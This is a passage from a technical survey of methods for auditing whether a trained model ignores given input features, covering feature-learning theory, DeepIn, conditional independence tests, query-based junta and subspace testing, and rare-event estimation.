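The number of steps has to be right. Each step shrinks the noise by a factor of about √(p/n), but it also shrinks the weakest relevant direction relative to the strongest by κ, the ratio of their eigenvalues. Stopping too early leaves noise in the weights, and stopping too late leaves all neurons pointing the same way. The sample size must exceed a constant times

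p log p · T²κ^(2T) + p^(1+1/T)κ².

One step requires order p² samples. If T grows like √(log p), the requirement exceeds p by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of p, which is close to the minimum that even exhaustive search needs. This result applies to very large p. With p = 10,000 and κ = 2, the best choice is T = 2, and the formula gives about 10 million samples, or 1,000 per input, before including the unknown constant.

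All polynomials have a generative exponent of at most 2, but the theorem also requires second moments to reveal every direction at once after the particular transformation ℓ′(0, y). This excludes responses whose directions become visible only in steps. It even excludes y = x₁ under squared loss or Huber loss (which grows only linearly for large errors), because the average of ℓ′(0, y)(x₁² − 1) is zero by symmetry.

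The choice of loss can determine whether a network's weights reveal a direction the labels depend on. In one experiment, the labels were, up to scale, the sum of the Hermite polynomials H₄(x₁) and H₄(x₂). With squared loss, no neuron aligned with either direction even at 80 samples per input. With Huber loss, the best neuron's alignment rose from near 0 to near 1 at around 20 samples per input. So if a direction is missing from the learned weights, that is weak evidence that the labels don't depend on it.

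More conventional training can need more data than the best algorithms. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies gradient descent on the full sample, without splitting it. For y = (bᵀx)², a single neuron found the direction b only above about 6 samples per input, while the best spectral method needs 0.5. Montanari and Wang prove that no fixed number of steps finds such directions as the number of inputs, p, grows. They predict the threshold for longer training using a heuristic argument, which simulations support. In one run with 17.5 samples per input, the training error fell while the neuron's weights were still almost perpendicular to b, and the weights turned toward b only later. A low training error therefore doesn't show that the weights have found the subspace the labels depend on.

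Theory is still far from covering the networks people use in practice. According to *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), nobody had fully described training on the target it studies before, even for just two ReLU neurons.

### DeepIn

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) proposes DeepIn, a method that learns both r and the relevant features. The network has the form g(Bx), where B is p × p. Training penalizes the lengths of B's rows and columns as well as the weights of g, and sets rows and columns shorter than a threshold to zero. The remaining rows are the combinations of features the network uses, and the remaining columns correspond to the selected features. Features whose columns are zero have no effect on the trained network's output at any input.

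It is harder to establish whether the labels also ignore those features. The main theorem proves "selection consistency", defined as getting the numbers of nonzero rows, nonzero columns and nonzero network weights right with probability approaching one. Read literally, this definition would include an estimator that selected the right number of features but the wrong ones, although the theorem's conditions do refer to the specific irrelevant features.

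Those conditions are demanding because every nonzero row, column and individual weight in the smallest adequate network must exceed a threshold that grows at least as fast as the square root of that network's size. With a million samples and 10,000 parameters, the threshold is above 0.1, ignoring constants. Like Xu and Yu's, this theorem concerns an exact minimizer, but the software uses stochastic gradient steps and tuned cutoffs.

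The simulation results are more encouraging. With 200 uncorrelated inputs and a true dimension r of 5, DeepIn estimated 4.4 dimensions on average and selected 96 percent of the relevant features and 1 percent of the irrelevant ones. In the two versions with correlated inputs, it selected 9 and 6 percent of the irrelevant features.

Results on real data varied. When predicting the number of comments on blog posts, DeepIn kept about 31 of 280 features, so its network certifiably ignores the other 249 or so. Its mean squared error was 0.460, compared with 0.537 for an ordinary network. On handwritten digits, the number of dimensions averaged 332 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 63, so it is hard to treat the number from any one run as the minimal dimension of the task.

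In a study of 295 people at risk of or with early Alzheimer's disease, DeepIn kept an average of 139 of 192 genes, with a standard deviation of 44. The paper highlights a 30 percent improvement over other feature-selecting networks, but the error was only about 3 percent lower than an ordinary network's, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs. DeepIn selected 64 genes consistently across repeated runs, but its own significance test gave 14 of them p-values above 0.05, so selection by the penalty is not evidence that a gene matters.

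### Using these results in an audit

The theorems about training describe what a given procedure will probably produce from a given kind of data. An auditor has one finished network and usually can't confirm that the labels depend on r linear combinations of the inputs, that the inputs are Gaussian, or that the optimizer reached the minimum. Even if the auditor could confirm all three, the theorems' conclusions are about the subspace the labels depend on or the prediction error, and a network can satisfy them while relying on something other than that subspace.

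To see this, take a network that Zhang, Wang and colleagues' procedure has trained successfully on labels that ignore x₃, and add one neuron that contributes

1,000 · max(0, x₃ − 8).

A standard Gaussian x₃ almost never exceeds 8, so the mean squared error rises by only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The bound on test error still holds in practice, but setting x₃ to 10 adds 2,000 to the output. Checking the first layer would prevent a false certificate, because the column for x₃ is no longer zero.

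A more reliable approach is to change the network and then verify the result. If W is close to rank r, the developer can project its rows onto their r leading directions. For the training procedure that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues study, the projection raises the expected loss by at most order √(p/T) after T steps. The auditor doesn't need that theorem and can measure the loss of accuracy on fresh samples. To remove a single feature, the developer can set its column to zero and retrain the later layers if necessary, and the auditor can measure the loss of accuracy in the same way. The null-space guarantee then holds exactly for the deployed network, provided that the developer deploys the modified version.

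If the developer keeps the original network, a small Wv still gives a bound,

|f(x + v) − f(x)| ≤ L‖Wv‖,

where L limits how steep the later layers can be. Suppose the column for x₃ has length 0.01. If the best provable L is 1,000, raising x₃ by one could still change the output by as much as 10.

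## Hypothesis tests that chosen features have no effect

An estimated subspace almost always gives an irrelevant feature some small weight. A hypothesis test checks whether that weight is larger than chance would usually produce. Statisticians usually set the test's error rate, the probability of rejecting "no effect" when the feature has none, at 5 percent. The test's power is the probability of rejecting "no effect" when the feature does have an effect.

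### Cook's coordinate test

Cook's 2004 paper on sliced inverse regression (SIR) gives a test for features chosen in advance. Its coordinate hypothesis is that the rows of B for those features are all zero. If the central subspace exists, Cook proves that this is equivalent to

y ⫫ (chosen features) | (all other features),

which means that once one knows the other features, the chosen ones add nothing about the response. If the rows are zero, Bᵀx doesn't involve the chosen features, so they can't add anything. Conversely, if the other features carry all the information, the subspace spanned by their axes is sufficient. It then contains the central subspace, so the rows for the chosen features are zero.

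The equivalence does not hold without a central subspace, as when two inputs are exact duplicates. The hypothesis of no effect can then be true of each input separately, even though the two together determine the response.

The test statistic comes from the slice means of SIR, projected onto the direction that belongs to the chosen feature. For a single feature this amounts to a simple calculation. Regress the feature on all the others, keep the residual e, and average it within each slice to get ē₁, …, ē_H. Then

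T = n · Σₕ wₕ ēₕ² / Var(e),

where wₕ is the share of samples in slice h. T/n is therefore the share of the residual's variance that the slices explain. If the linearity condition holds and the feature is irrelevant, T approaches a weighted sum of H independent chi-squared variables with one degree of freedom each, and one can estimate the weights from the data.

For Gaussian inputs that satisfy the coverage condition, one weight is 0, r weights are 1 − λⱼ, where the λⱼ are the nonzero eigenvalues of the SIR matrix, and the rest are 1. With y = x₁ + 0.2ε and five slices, the weights are 1, 1, 1, 0.14 and 0, and the test rejects at the 5 percent level when T exceeds about 8. At n = 1,000, this means the test rejects when the slices explain more than about 0.8 percent of the residual's variance.

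### Error rates and power

Cook simulated this model 1,000 times with five independent Gaussian inputs. At the 5 percent level, the test with estimated weights wrongly rejected the hypothesis that an irrelevant feature has no effect 9.1 percent of the time with 50 samples, 6.1 percent with 100 and 5.3 percent with 200. With ten inputs and a response that depends on two of them, the rate was still 7.0 percent at 200 samples and fell to 4.8 percent at 400. Cook tried no more than 12 inputs.

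Error rates were similar with ten strongly skewed inputs, but those inputs were independent of one another. This was an easy case, because an irrelevant feature that is independent of the others has the same average in every slice whether or not the linearity condition holds. The test fails for f = x₁ when x₂ follows a curve in x₁, the example in which SIR wrongly reported x₂. With n = 1,000 and five slices, T for x₂ is about 169, so the test almost always rejects the hypothesis that x₂ has no effect, even though the model ignores x₂.

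To measure power, Cook compared the test with the standard t-test from linear regression. The response was x₁ plus noise, with five inputs and 200 samples. The table shows how often each test detected x₁ at the 5 percent level.

| Noise | t-test | Coordinate test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 6.4 | 58% | 36% |
| Strongly skewed, standard deviation 6.4 | 59% | 93% |
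| Gaussian, standard deviation exp(1.5x₁) | 63% | 100% |

The t-test is better in the second row because its assumptions hold exactly there. In the last row, x₁ also changes the spread of the response. That makes the linear slope hard to estimate, but it helps the coordinate test, which uses the whole distribution of the response.

A second version of the test uses only the r leading directions. Using the known value r = 1 raises the power in the second row from 36 to 47 percent. But the test can miss a feature if r is set too low. For y = x₁ − x₂ + exp(x₁ + x₂) + ε, where the true r is 2, the test with r set to 1 found only x₁. Cook considers the first version safe when r is unclear.

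### Why failing to reject is not evidence of no effect

Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and y = x₂². By symmetry, the mean of x₂ in every slice is zero, as it would be for an irrelevant feature. The test with estimated weights rejects the hypothesis that x₂ has no effect about 5 percent of the time. The version with simple weights rejects it about 9 percent of the time, because x₂ varies more in some slices than in others. Neither rate rises with the sample size, so the test has no systematic power to detect x₂, the only feature that affects y.

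The coverage condition fails here. Cook notes that the limiting distribution of T doesn't require that condition, but without it the test covers only the part of the central subspace that SIR can find. A test built on SAVE would detect x₂² but still miss the three-way parity sign(x₁x₂x₃).

Noise can also make the coordinate test miss a feature that SIR can find. In the second row of the table, the test missed x₁ 64 percent of the time. Correlated features are another reason for a high p-value. In Cook's regression of lean body mass on eight measurements from 202 athletes, red cell count had a p-value of 0.090. The p-value fell to 0.004 after Cook dropped four of the other measurements, including hematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells occupy). Dropping them changed the hypothesis as well as the power, because "all other features" now referred to a shorter list.

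Supporting a claim of no effect requires an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the effect is at least some margin Δ. Rejecting that hypothesis shows, with a stated error rate, that the effect is smaller than Δ. The test requires a measure of the effect, a margin chosen in advance, and the distribution of the estimate when the true effect equals the margin.

An equivalence test could use T to bound the share of a feature's variance that the slices explain. If n = 1,000 and T = 4, a 95 percent upper bound on that share is roughly 0.8 percent. But if y = x₂², x₂ would usually get a similar bound, because the slices explain none of its variance. The test therefore needs a measure that is zero only when the feature has no effect. The mean squared change in the output when the feature is redrawn has this property if no other feature duplicates it, but estimating that change from a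 fixed sample requires assumptions about the link.

### Testing many features at once

If an auditor tests 10,000 irrelevant features at the 5 percent level, about 500 will appear to matter. A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those reported. Zhao and Xing (2022), in *On the Testing of Multiple Hypothesis in Sliced Inverse Regression*, do this with an "angular balanced statistic":

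1. Split the sample at random into two halves.
2. In each half, and for each slice, regress an indicator of belonging to the slice on all the inputs. Each feature now has one coefficient per slice in each half.
3. For feature j, multiply its coefficient in the first half by the matching one in the second half, and add up the products over the slices to get Aⱼ.
4. Report the features for which Aⱼ exceeds a threshold t.

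The coefficients of a relevant feature tend to agree between the halves, which makes Aⱼ positive. The coefficients of an irrelevant feature are noise, so Aⱼ is as likely to be below −t as above t. The number of features below −t therefore estimates the number of false discoveries above t. If 3 features are below −t and 30 are above t, the estimated false discovery rate is 10 percent. The method uses the smallest t that keeps this estimate within the chosen limit.

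Zhao and Xing prove that the false discovery rate stays within the limit as n and p grow. The proof requires inputs with light tails, no direction with a variance near zero or infinity, enough variation of the inputs within every slice, and weak dependence between the statistics of irrelevant features. It also requires p³, times further factors, to be small compared with n, but in the simulations p was 200 and n was 1,000, so p³ was 8,000 times n. The theorem bounds how far Aⱼ can be from symmetric, measured as a difference between two probabilities. That difference can't exceed 1, but at the simulated size the bound is 7.6 times an unspecified constant, so the evidence at realistic sizes comes from experiments.

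In four models with two to five relevant directions, the method kept false discoveries within the limit and had more power than three alternatives. One alternative, Cook's test with a standard correction for multiple testing, did well with uncorrelated inputs, but as the correlation increased, it lost power and made too many false discoveries. The new method also maintained its error rate and power when Zhao and Xing took the inputs from brain scans, whose distributions are skewed and have several peaks.

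A limit on false discoveries doesn't limit the number of relevant features the method misses. If y = x₂², the coefficients of x₂ are noise in both halves, and the method treats x₂ as irrelevant. The limit also doesn't give a confidence level for any single feature. An auditor who reports 100 features at a 10 percent false discovery rate should expect up to about ten to be wrong, without knowing which.

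### No test is valid for every input distribution

Cook's test makes errors when the linearity condition fails, but any test with useful power needs some assumption about the distribution. Shah and Peters (2019) prove this in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test's false positive rate is at most 5 percent for every continuous distribution in which the chosen feature adds nothing to the others, then its power is at most 5 percent against every continuous distribution in which the feature does add something. This holds at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

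The proof hides the chosen feature, x₁, in the remote digits of another feature, x₂. Suppose the response depends on both, and one sample has x₁ = 0.52 (after rounding) and x₂ = 0.3718. The proof replaces x₂ with 0.3718000052, and changes every other sample in the same way. The last digits of the new x₂ now give x₁, so x₁ adds no further information, and "x₁ has no effect" is true of the new distribution. Every value of x₂ has moved by less than a hundred-millionth, so the test rejects about as often as before. By assumption it rejects at most 5 percent of the time under the new distribution, so it can't reject much more often than that under the original one.

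Shah and Peters also add even smaller noise to keep the distribution continuous. Because a test could depend on remote digits, they consider many ways of hiding x₁ and show that the test fails on at least one of them.

The theorem doesn't apply when the other features take only a few values. Ordinary independence tests then work within each group of samples that have the same values for those features. But with many features, hardly any two samples have the same values for all of them.

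The hypothesis is true in the altered data only if the response depends on the ninth and tenth digits of x₂. No one expects a trained network to behave this way. A limit on how steeply the network's output can change would rule it out, but that limit is an assumption about the model. The theorem shows that an auditor with a fixed sample must make some assumption of this kind to get a valid error rate.

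### The generalized covariance measure

Shah and Peters propose a test whose main assumption is easier to judge. Regress the chosen feature on the other features, and the response on the same features, by any method. Multiply the two residuals for each sample to get R₁, …, Rₙ, and compute

√n · (mean of the Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of the Rᵢ).

If the chosen feature adds nothing, this ratio is approximately standard Gaussian, so the 5 percent test rejects when the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

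The regressions only have to be moderately accurate. The bias in the mean of the Rᵢ comes mostly from the product of the two regressions' errors, and it only has to be small compared with 1/√n. It is enough for both mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/√n, so at n = 10,000 they should be well below 0.01. Shah and Peters prove that a standard kernel regression meets this requirement for a broad class of smooth functions.

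No sample is large enough to keep the error rate at or below 5 percent for every function. In one experiment, x₁ and y both equaled exp(−z²/2) sin(az) plus independent noise, where z was the only other feature. For large a, the regression can't fit the oscillations, so both residuals contain them and are correlated. For each of n = 100, 1,000 and 10,000, Shah and Peters found a value of a that pushed the error rate above 5 percent.

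Like Cook's test, the measure misses x₂ in y = x₂² with independent standard Gaussian inputs, because the residuals are x₂ and x₂² − 1, and their product averages zero. It also misses x₁ in y = sign(x₁x₂). Shah and Peters extend the test to several transformed versions of the feature at once, using the largest ratio. Adding x₂² reveals the first dependence, and adding x₁x₂ reveals the second because its product with y is |x₁x₂|, which averages 0.64. The investigator must choose these transformations without looking at the data, so the test covers only the kinds of dependence the investigator anticipated.

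### Randomization tests when the input distribution is known

The main reply to the impossibility theorem is that the investigator sometimes knows how the inputs are distributed. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, introduced the conditional randomization test for this case. It assumes nothing about how the response depends on the inputs:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how strongly the response depends on feature i, such as how much the feature improves a predictor.
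2. In every sample, replace feature i with a random draw from its distribution given the other features. Leave the response and the other features as they are.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat the process K times.
4. Set p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real data) / (1 + K).

If feature i adds nothing, the real column and its copies are interchangeable, so the real column is no more likely than any copy to score highest. With 99 copies, it beats them all at most 1 percent of the time. This bound holds exactly for every sample size and every statistic. For y = x₂², one could use the correlation between y and x₂², which has high power.

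The test is consistent with Shah and Peters, who point out that the hypothesis is testable when the distribution of x₁ given x₂ is known. Hiding x₁ in the digits of x₂ would change that distribution, so knowing it rules this out. The test can still be valid but have no power. For example, if x₂ duplicates x₁ exactly, every copy is identical to the real column, so p is always 1.

The assumed distribution of the feature has to be accurate. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, prove that a wrong distribution raises the error rate by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of the whole column of n values. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The bound is essentially tight for the worst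 choice of statistic. If the feature is Gaussian and the assumed mean is off by 1 percent of a standard deviation in every sample, the bound allows an increase of 13 percentage points with 1,000 samples and 38 with 10,000, so a larger sample requires a more accurate distribution.

Berrett and colleagues also propose permuting the feature's observed values instead of drawing new ones, with probabilities that preserve the feature's relationship to the others. This version can remain valid despite some errors in the assumed distribution that would invalidate the original, and it often had a much lower error rate in simulations.

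Candès and colleagues list three situations in which it is reasonable to assume that the input distribution is known. The investigator may control the inputs, as in genetic crosses or studies of how a climate model responds to its settings. There may be far more input samples without responses than with them. Or the inputs may be much better understood than the response. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022), however, calls the assumption very strong and says that the input distribution is usually hard to estimate.

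An auditor who queries the model on random inputs they drew themselves is in the first situation and knows the distribution exactly. But that auditor can also change one feature and query again. If the model is noise-free, two different outputs prove that it relies on that feature. The randomization test is more useful to an auditor who receives a fixed set of outputs on inputs that someone else drew by a documented procedure.

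With a log of ordinary use, the auditor has to estimate the distribution from additional inputs. According to Berrett and colleagues, estimating k unknown parameters from N extra inputs increases the error rate by an amount of order √(nk/N). With n = 1,000 and k = 100, keeping this increase below 0.1 takes about 10 million extra inputs. *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters* (2025) offers a way to avoid needing these inputs if the auditor knows the family of distributions but not its parameters. Its method draws copies that match the real data on summaries containing all the information about the parameters, which makes the test exact without estimating the parameters. The auditor still has to specify the family correctly, which no one can do for images or text.

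### Tests applied to trained models

Most of these tests were designed for noisy labels. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) argues that testing conditional independence makes little sense for the output of a dense neural network, because changing any input changes the output at least slightly. There are exceptions, such as when later layers cancel a feature, but the argument holds for most features of most networks. For those features, the hypothesis of no effect is false before anyone collects data, and a test with enough power would reject it even if the effect were one part in a billion. An auditor needs to know how large the effect is.

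Burns and colleagues test a different hypothesis, which concerns a single prediction. They redraw a feature's value many times, conditional on the other features, run the model on each version, and count how often the output is at least as high as the original. A low count means that the feature's actual value made the output unusually high. The test explains a prediction, but it can't show that the model ignores a feature. If f = x₃ and x₃ is zero, about half of the redrawn values give a higher output, so the test detects no effect even though x₃ is the only feature the model uses.

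*Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks* (2025) tests whether a feature affects the average response, which for a noise-free model is the same as having any effect. The test can handle many inputs and several outputs, and can detect effects that shrink as 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The impossibility theorem still applies, so the test needs assumptions, and its error rate depends on how well the networks learn the relationships among the inputs.

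Some recent tests condition on something other than the remaining features. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) develops tests that need no labeled data. One proposed use is to check whether a classifier's output is independent of a protected variable, such as race, among people with the same true label. This independence is a standard fairness criterion, but testing for it doesn't show which inputs the model uses, because a classifier that never receives race can still fail the test through correlated inputs.

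For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, then analyzes the trained model to find which of them it relies on. *CAFÉ* (2025) tests whether a model still depends on a feature after its developer has tried to remove that dependence. It changes the feature in a real input, adjusts the other features that the change would affect, and compares the model's two outputs. The adjustments are estimated from data, and according to the paper, errors in these estimates change the size of the measured influence but never determine whether the test flags a model that ignores the feature.

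## What can be certified by querying the model

An auditor who can query a model can test one named feature without estimating a subspace or assuming anything about the link function. Each trial has three steps:

1. Draw an input from the distribution of interest and record the model's output.
2. Redraw the feature and leave all the others as they are.
3. Query the model again and compare the two outputs.

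Let q be the probability that a trial changes the output. The chance of seeing no change in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 1 percent when n = 100,000 and q = 0.000046. If the output never changes in 100,000 trials, the auditor can therefore state with 99 percent confidence that q is below 0.000046. This certificate assumes only that the trials are independent draws from the stated distribution. If three trials change the output, the bound rises to about 0.0001, and each change proves that the model relies on the feature.

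A yes/no decision either changes or it doesn't, but for a numerical output the auditor needs a tolerance, such as 0.01, so that negligible changes don't count.

A bound q on how often the output changes doesn't limit the average size of the change. In *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) define the influence of a set of features as the average absolute change in the output from redrawing those features. They give an example in which no fixed number of queries can bound this average. The example starts with a function that ignores a feature, then replaces its output with A on one half of a tiny, randomly placed ball and −A on the other half. If the ball is small enough, no query is likely to land in it, but a large enough A still makes the average change arbitrarily large. If all outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average change is at most q.

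Redrawing is inefficient for features that rarely vary. If one image in 10,000 has a watermark, redrawing the watermark independently adds or removes it in only about 20 of 100,000 trials. Even if the output stays the same in all 20, the watermark could still change it 21 percent of the time. An auditor who compares every image with and without the watermark gets 100,000 informative trials from the same number of images.

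Testing 10,000 features separately, with 99 percent confidence that all the bounds hold, raises the bound for each from 0.000046 to 0.00014. For yes/no decisions, redrawing many features at once avoids this increase. If the decision is "yes" with probability u given the features held fixed, two independent draws of the rest disagree with probability 2u(1 − u). Holding more features fixed never raises the average of this probability, so redrawing a group changes the decision at least as often as redrawing any one member. If an auditor redraws 9,990 features together 100,000 times without a change, the bound of 0.000046 holds for all of them at once.

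### Conditions too rare to sample

A model might use a feature only under a condition that one trial in ten million meets. A test with 100,000 trials would reveal the dependence about 1 percent of the time, but if the model receives ten million inputs a day, it would meet the condition about once a day. To bring the bound on q down to one in ten million, the auditor needs 46 million trials without a change.

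Arora and colleagues prove that any test of whether a function depends on at most s features needs at least order 1/ε queries, where ε is the smallest average difference the test has to detect, even if it chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. But an auditor who already suspects a particular condition can create it deliberately.

Estimating a small probability takes more runs than bounding it. According to *SCARCE* (2026), estimating a probability of about 10⁻⁵ to within 10 percent takes on the order of ten million independent runs. That many runs produce about 100 events, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10 percent.

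*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extends it to values not seen in the sample. On small language models, both methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

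*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a score has to pass nine levels, and a tenth of the cases that reach each level pass it, the final event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, but each factor of one tenth is easy to estimate. The paper applies this method to the internal activations of transformers with one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimate has no guaranteed error bound, because the method draws activations from a fitted distribution that may differ from the true one. Importance sampling often found no triggering input in this range and returned an estimate of zero, which an auditor could mistake for safety.

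All of these methods need some sign that an input is getting closer to the rare event. If a model behaves differently only when x₃ lies between 7.300 and 7.301, and nothing the auditor can measure changes as x₃ approaches that interval, the auditor has no sequence of intermediate events to follow.

### Counting the features that matter

Instead of testing a named feature, an auditor can test whether the model depends on at most s features, without knowing which. Arora and colleagues give such a test for numerical outputs and standard Gaussian inputs:

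1. Assign the p features at random to buckets, with the number of buckets of order s², so that relevant features rarely share one.
2. Draw an input, and redraw the features in all buckets not yet flagged.
3. If the output changes, find a responsible bucket by binary search. Give only half of the redrawn buckets their new values. The output at this halfway input must differ from at least one of the two original outputs, which shows in which half to continue. Flag the bucket where the search ends.
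4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a number of times of order s/ε, and reject if more than s buckets are flagged.

As in the distribution-free tests for yes/no inputs, the test flags a bucket only when it has a pair of inputs proving that the model relies on a feature in that bucket, so it never rejects a function of s or fewer features.

The test also has to reject functions that are ε-far from this class, meaning that their average absolute difference from every function of at most s features is at least ε. Let S be any set of at most s features. If we freeze the features outside S at any values, the resulting function depends only on S, so it differs from the original by at least ε on average. Redrawing the features outside S therefore changes the output by at least ε on average. So as long as the test has found at most s relevant features, the remaining features still have influence that later rounds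 can detect.

The test uses on the order of (s log s)/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, and this number doesn't depend on p. A single run rejects an ε-far function with probability at least 2/3. Since the test never rejects wrongly, an auditor can run it five times and reject if any run does, which reduces the chance of missing an ε-far function to at most 1 in 243.

With p = 10,000, s = 10 and 1,000 buckets, each bucket holds ten features, so continuing the binary search inside a flagged bucket would identify a relevant feature in three or four more queries. However, the proof requires rounding errors in the outputs to be below ε/(16s²). For ε = 0.01 that is about 0.000006, so the proof doesn't cover an interface that rounds to four decimal places.

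A trained network may depend slightly on every feature, so a test that accepts only exact functions of s features may reject it because of those slight dependences alone. Tolerant tests also accept functions that are close to a function of s features, but they need more queries. For yes/no inputs, one tolerant test has a query count that grows like 2ˢ, and *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021) gives one whose query count grows more slowly than exponentially in s.

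### Testing for an unknown subspace

A model that depends on the sum of 1,000 features has a one-dimensional central subspace but 1,000 relevant features, so a test that counts features doesn't detect that the model depends on only one direction. The test for linear juntas by De and colleagues instead checks whether the output depends on at most r directions, and the auditor doesn't need to know those directions. It applies to models that output 1 or −1 on standard Gaussian inputs.

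**Smoothing.** Because the output f is flat except for jumps, the test replaces it with an average over noisy copies of the input,

F(c) = E[f(√(1 − h²) · c + h · z)],

where c is a point drawn at random, z is standard Gaussian noise and h sets the amount of noise. If f depends on only r directions, so does F, and all its gradients lie in the relevant subspace.

**Local linear parts.** By Stein's lemma, the gradient of F at c is a multiple of the vector

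w = E[f(√(1 − h²) · c + h · z) · z],

which describes how the output tends to vary with the noise around c. Merely writing down w takes p numbers, so computing it would make the cost depend on p.

**The Gram matrix.** The test needs only the inner products wᵢ · wⱼ for pairs of random points cᵢ and cⱼ. To estimate one, draw two noise vectors z and z′ whose matching coordinates have a small correlation ρ. Query the model near cᵢ with noise z and near cⱼ with noise z′. The covariance of the two outputs is

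ρ · (wᵢ · wⱼ) + an error of at most ρ²,

so dividing it by ρ gives the inner product to within ρ. With ρ = 0.05, roughly 160,000 pairs of queries bring the standard error down to 0.05, whether the model has ten inputs or ten million.

The rank check uses the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products of the gradients. Its rank is the number of dimensions the gradients span. For sign(x₁ + x₂), all gradients are parallel, so the rank is 1. For sign(x₁x₂), the gradient at (0, 1) points along x₁ and the gradient at (1, 0) points along x₂, so the rank is 2. The check accepts if the (r + 1)th eigenvalue of the estimated Gram matrix is at most ε²/16.

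In this test, a model is "ε-far" if it disagrees with every suitable function of r directions on at least a share ε of Gaussian inputs. De and colleagues show that for such a model and any r directions already found, there is a reasonable chance that the gradient at a new random point has a component outside their span. Otherwise, the Poincaré inequality would imply that the smoothed function is close to a function of those r directions. With enough random points, r + 1 eigenvalues are therefore at least ε²/8, and estimation error can't push all of them below the threshold.

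With probability at least 0.9, the test accepts a model that depends on r directions and rejects one that is ε-far from every such model. It may give either answer for models in between. Acceptance is therefore evidence that the model agrees with some function of r directions on most Gaussian inputs, but it doesn't identify the directions or rule out different behavior on a small share of inputs.

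The number of queries is polynomial in r, 1/ε and the size a of the boundary between the model's two outputs, and independent of p, but it is too large for practical use. The proof uses on the order of ra²/ε⁷ random points, which is 20 million for r = 2, a = 1 and ε = 0.1. The Gram matrix then has about 200 trillion distinct entries, each of which takes many queries to estimate.

### Why the boundary has to be limited

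Boundary area measures how much of the Gaussian distribution lies close to the boundary between the two outputs. It is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, for sign(x₁), and at most of order r for a decision based on r half-spaces. Smoothing preserves a function well only if this area is small. De and colleagues use an inequality of Michel Ledoux, which implies that noise with h = 0.14 changes sign(x₁) on at most 4.5 percent of inputs. For a function with ten times the boundary area, the limit is 45 percent, so the smoothed function may barely resemble the original.

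De and colleagues use thin random strips to prove that some such limit is necessary. They choose a random direction in the plane, cut a band perpendicular to it into many parallel strips of random width, and assign each strip the output 1 or −1 by a coin flip. This function depends on one direction. To make a second function, they draw a line across all the strips at a random position and reverse every output on one side of it. With high probability, this second function is far from every function of a single direction.

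To tell the two functions apart, an auditor needs two queries in the same strip on opposite sides of the extra line. Without such a pair, the answers look like coin flips under both functions. Queries far apart almost never fall in the same strip, since the auditor doesn't know the direction of the strips, and queries close together almost never fall on opposite sides of the line.

The proof shows that a test that fixes all its queries in advance must make at least order a^(1/10) of them for a function with boundary area a. This bound is weak, since an area of ten billion corresponds to only about ten queries. But it grows without limit, so no fixed number of queries is enough for functions of every boundary area. A test that chooses its queries one at a time needs at least order log a, because q yes/no answers can lead it to fewer than 2^q different queries across all possible sequences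 of answers.

An auditor can check the limit on boundary area because the linear-junta test begins with a separate test of it, which uses a number of queries polynomial in a/ε. A model that passes is close to a function with a small boundary, but it can still be irregular on a small share of inputs, and a rare condition there could go undetected.

### Allowing for exceptions

De, Mossel and Neeman (2020), in *Robust testing of low-dimensional functions*, consider it unrealistic to expect a trained model to depend exactly on a few directions. Their later test distinguishes models that disagree with some function of r directions on at most a share c₁ of inputs from models that disagree with every such function on at least a larger share c₂. For example, an auditor could accept a model with exceptions on at most 1 percent of inputs and reject one with exceptions on at least 5 percent.

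The test computes gradients of the smoothed function at random points and keeps the directions in which they are large on average, much as the average gradient outer product does. It then compares the model with a finite list of functions, chosen so that every sufficiently smooth function of r directions in the subspace spanned by the kept directions is close to one on the list. The difficulty is that a model with exceptions can be about equally close to many different functions of r directions. The proof shows that the best match within this subspace is nearly as close to the model as the best match overall.

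The table compares the three tests. For none of them does the number of queries grow with p.

| What the test looks for | Accepts | Rejects | Order of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few features | Functions of at most s features | Functions whose average difference from all of these is at least ε | (s log s)/ε, times logarithms |
| Few directions | Functions of r directions with boundary area at most a | Functions that disagree with all of these on a share ε of inputs | Polynomial in r, a and 1/ε |
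| Few directions, with exceptions | Functions that disagree with one of these on a share c₁ or less | Functions that disagree with all of these on a share c₂ or more | r to a power that is polynomial in a/(c₂ − c₁) |

### Why queries can replace so many samples

When p = 10,000, known efficient methods for general directions need on the order of a million random samples to detect the three-way parity sign(x₁x₂x₃), because positive and negative contributions from different regions cancel.

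Queries around one point prevent the cancellation. Take the point c at which every feature equals 1, and query the model at (c + z)/√2 for random Gaussian z. The average of the output times z₁ is then

(2Φ(1) − 1)² · 2φ(1) ≈ 0.23,

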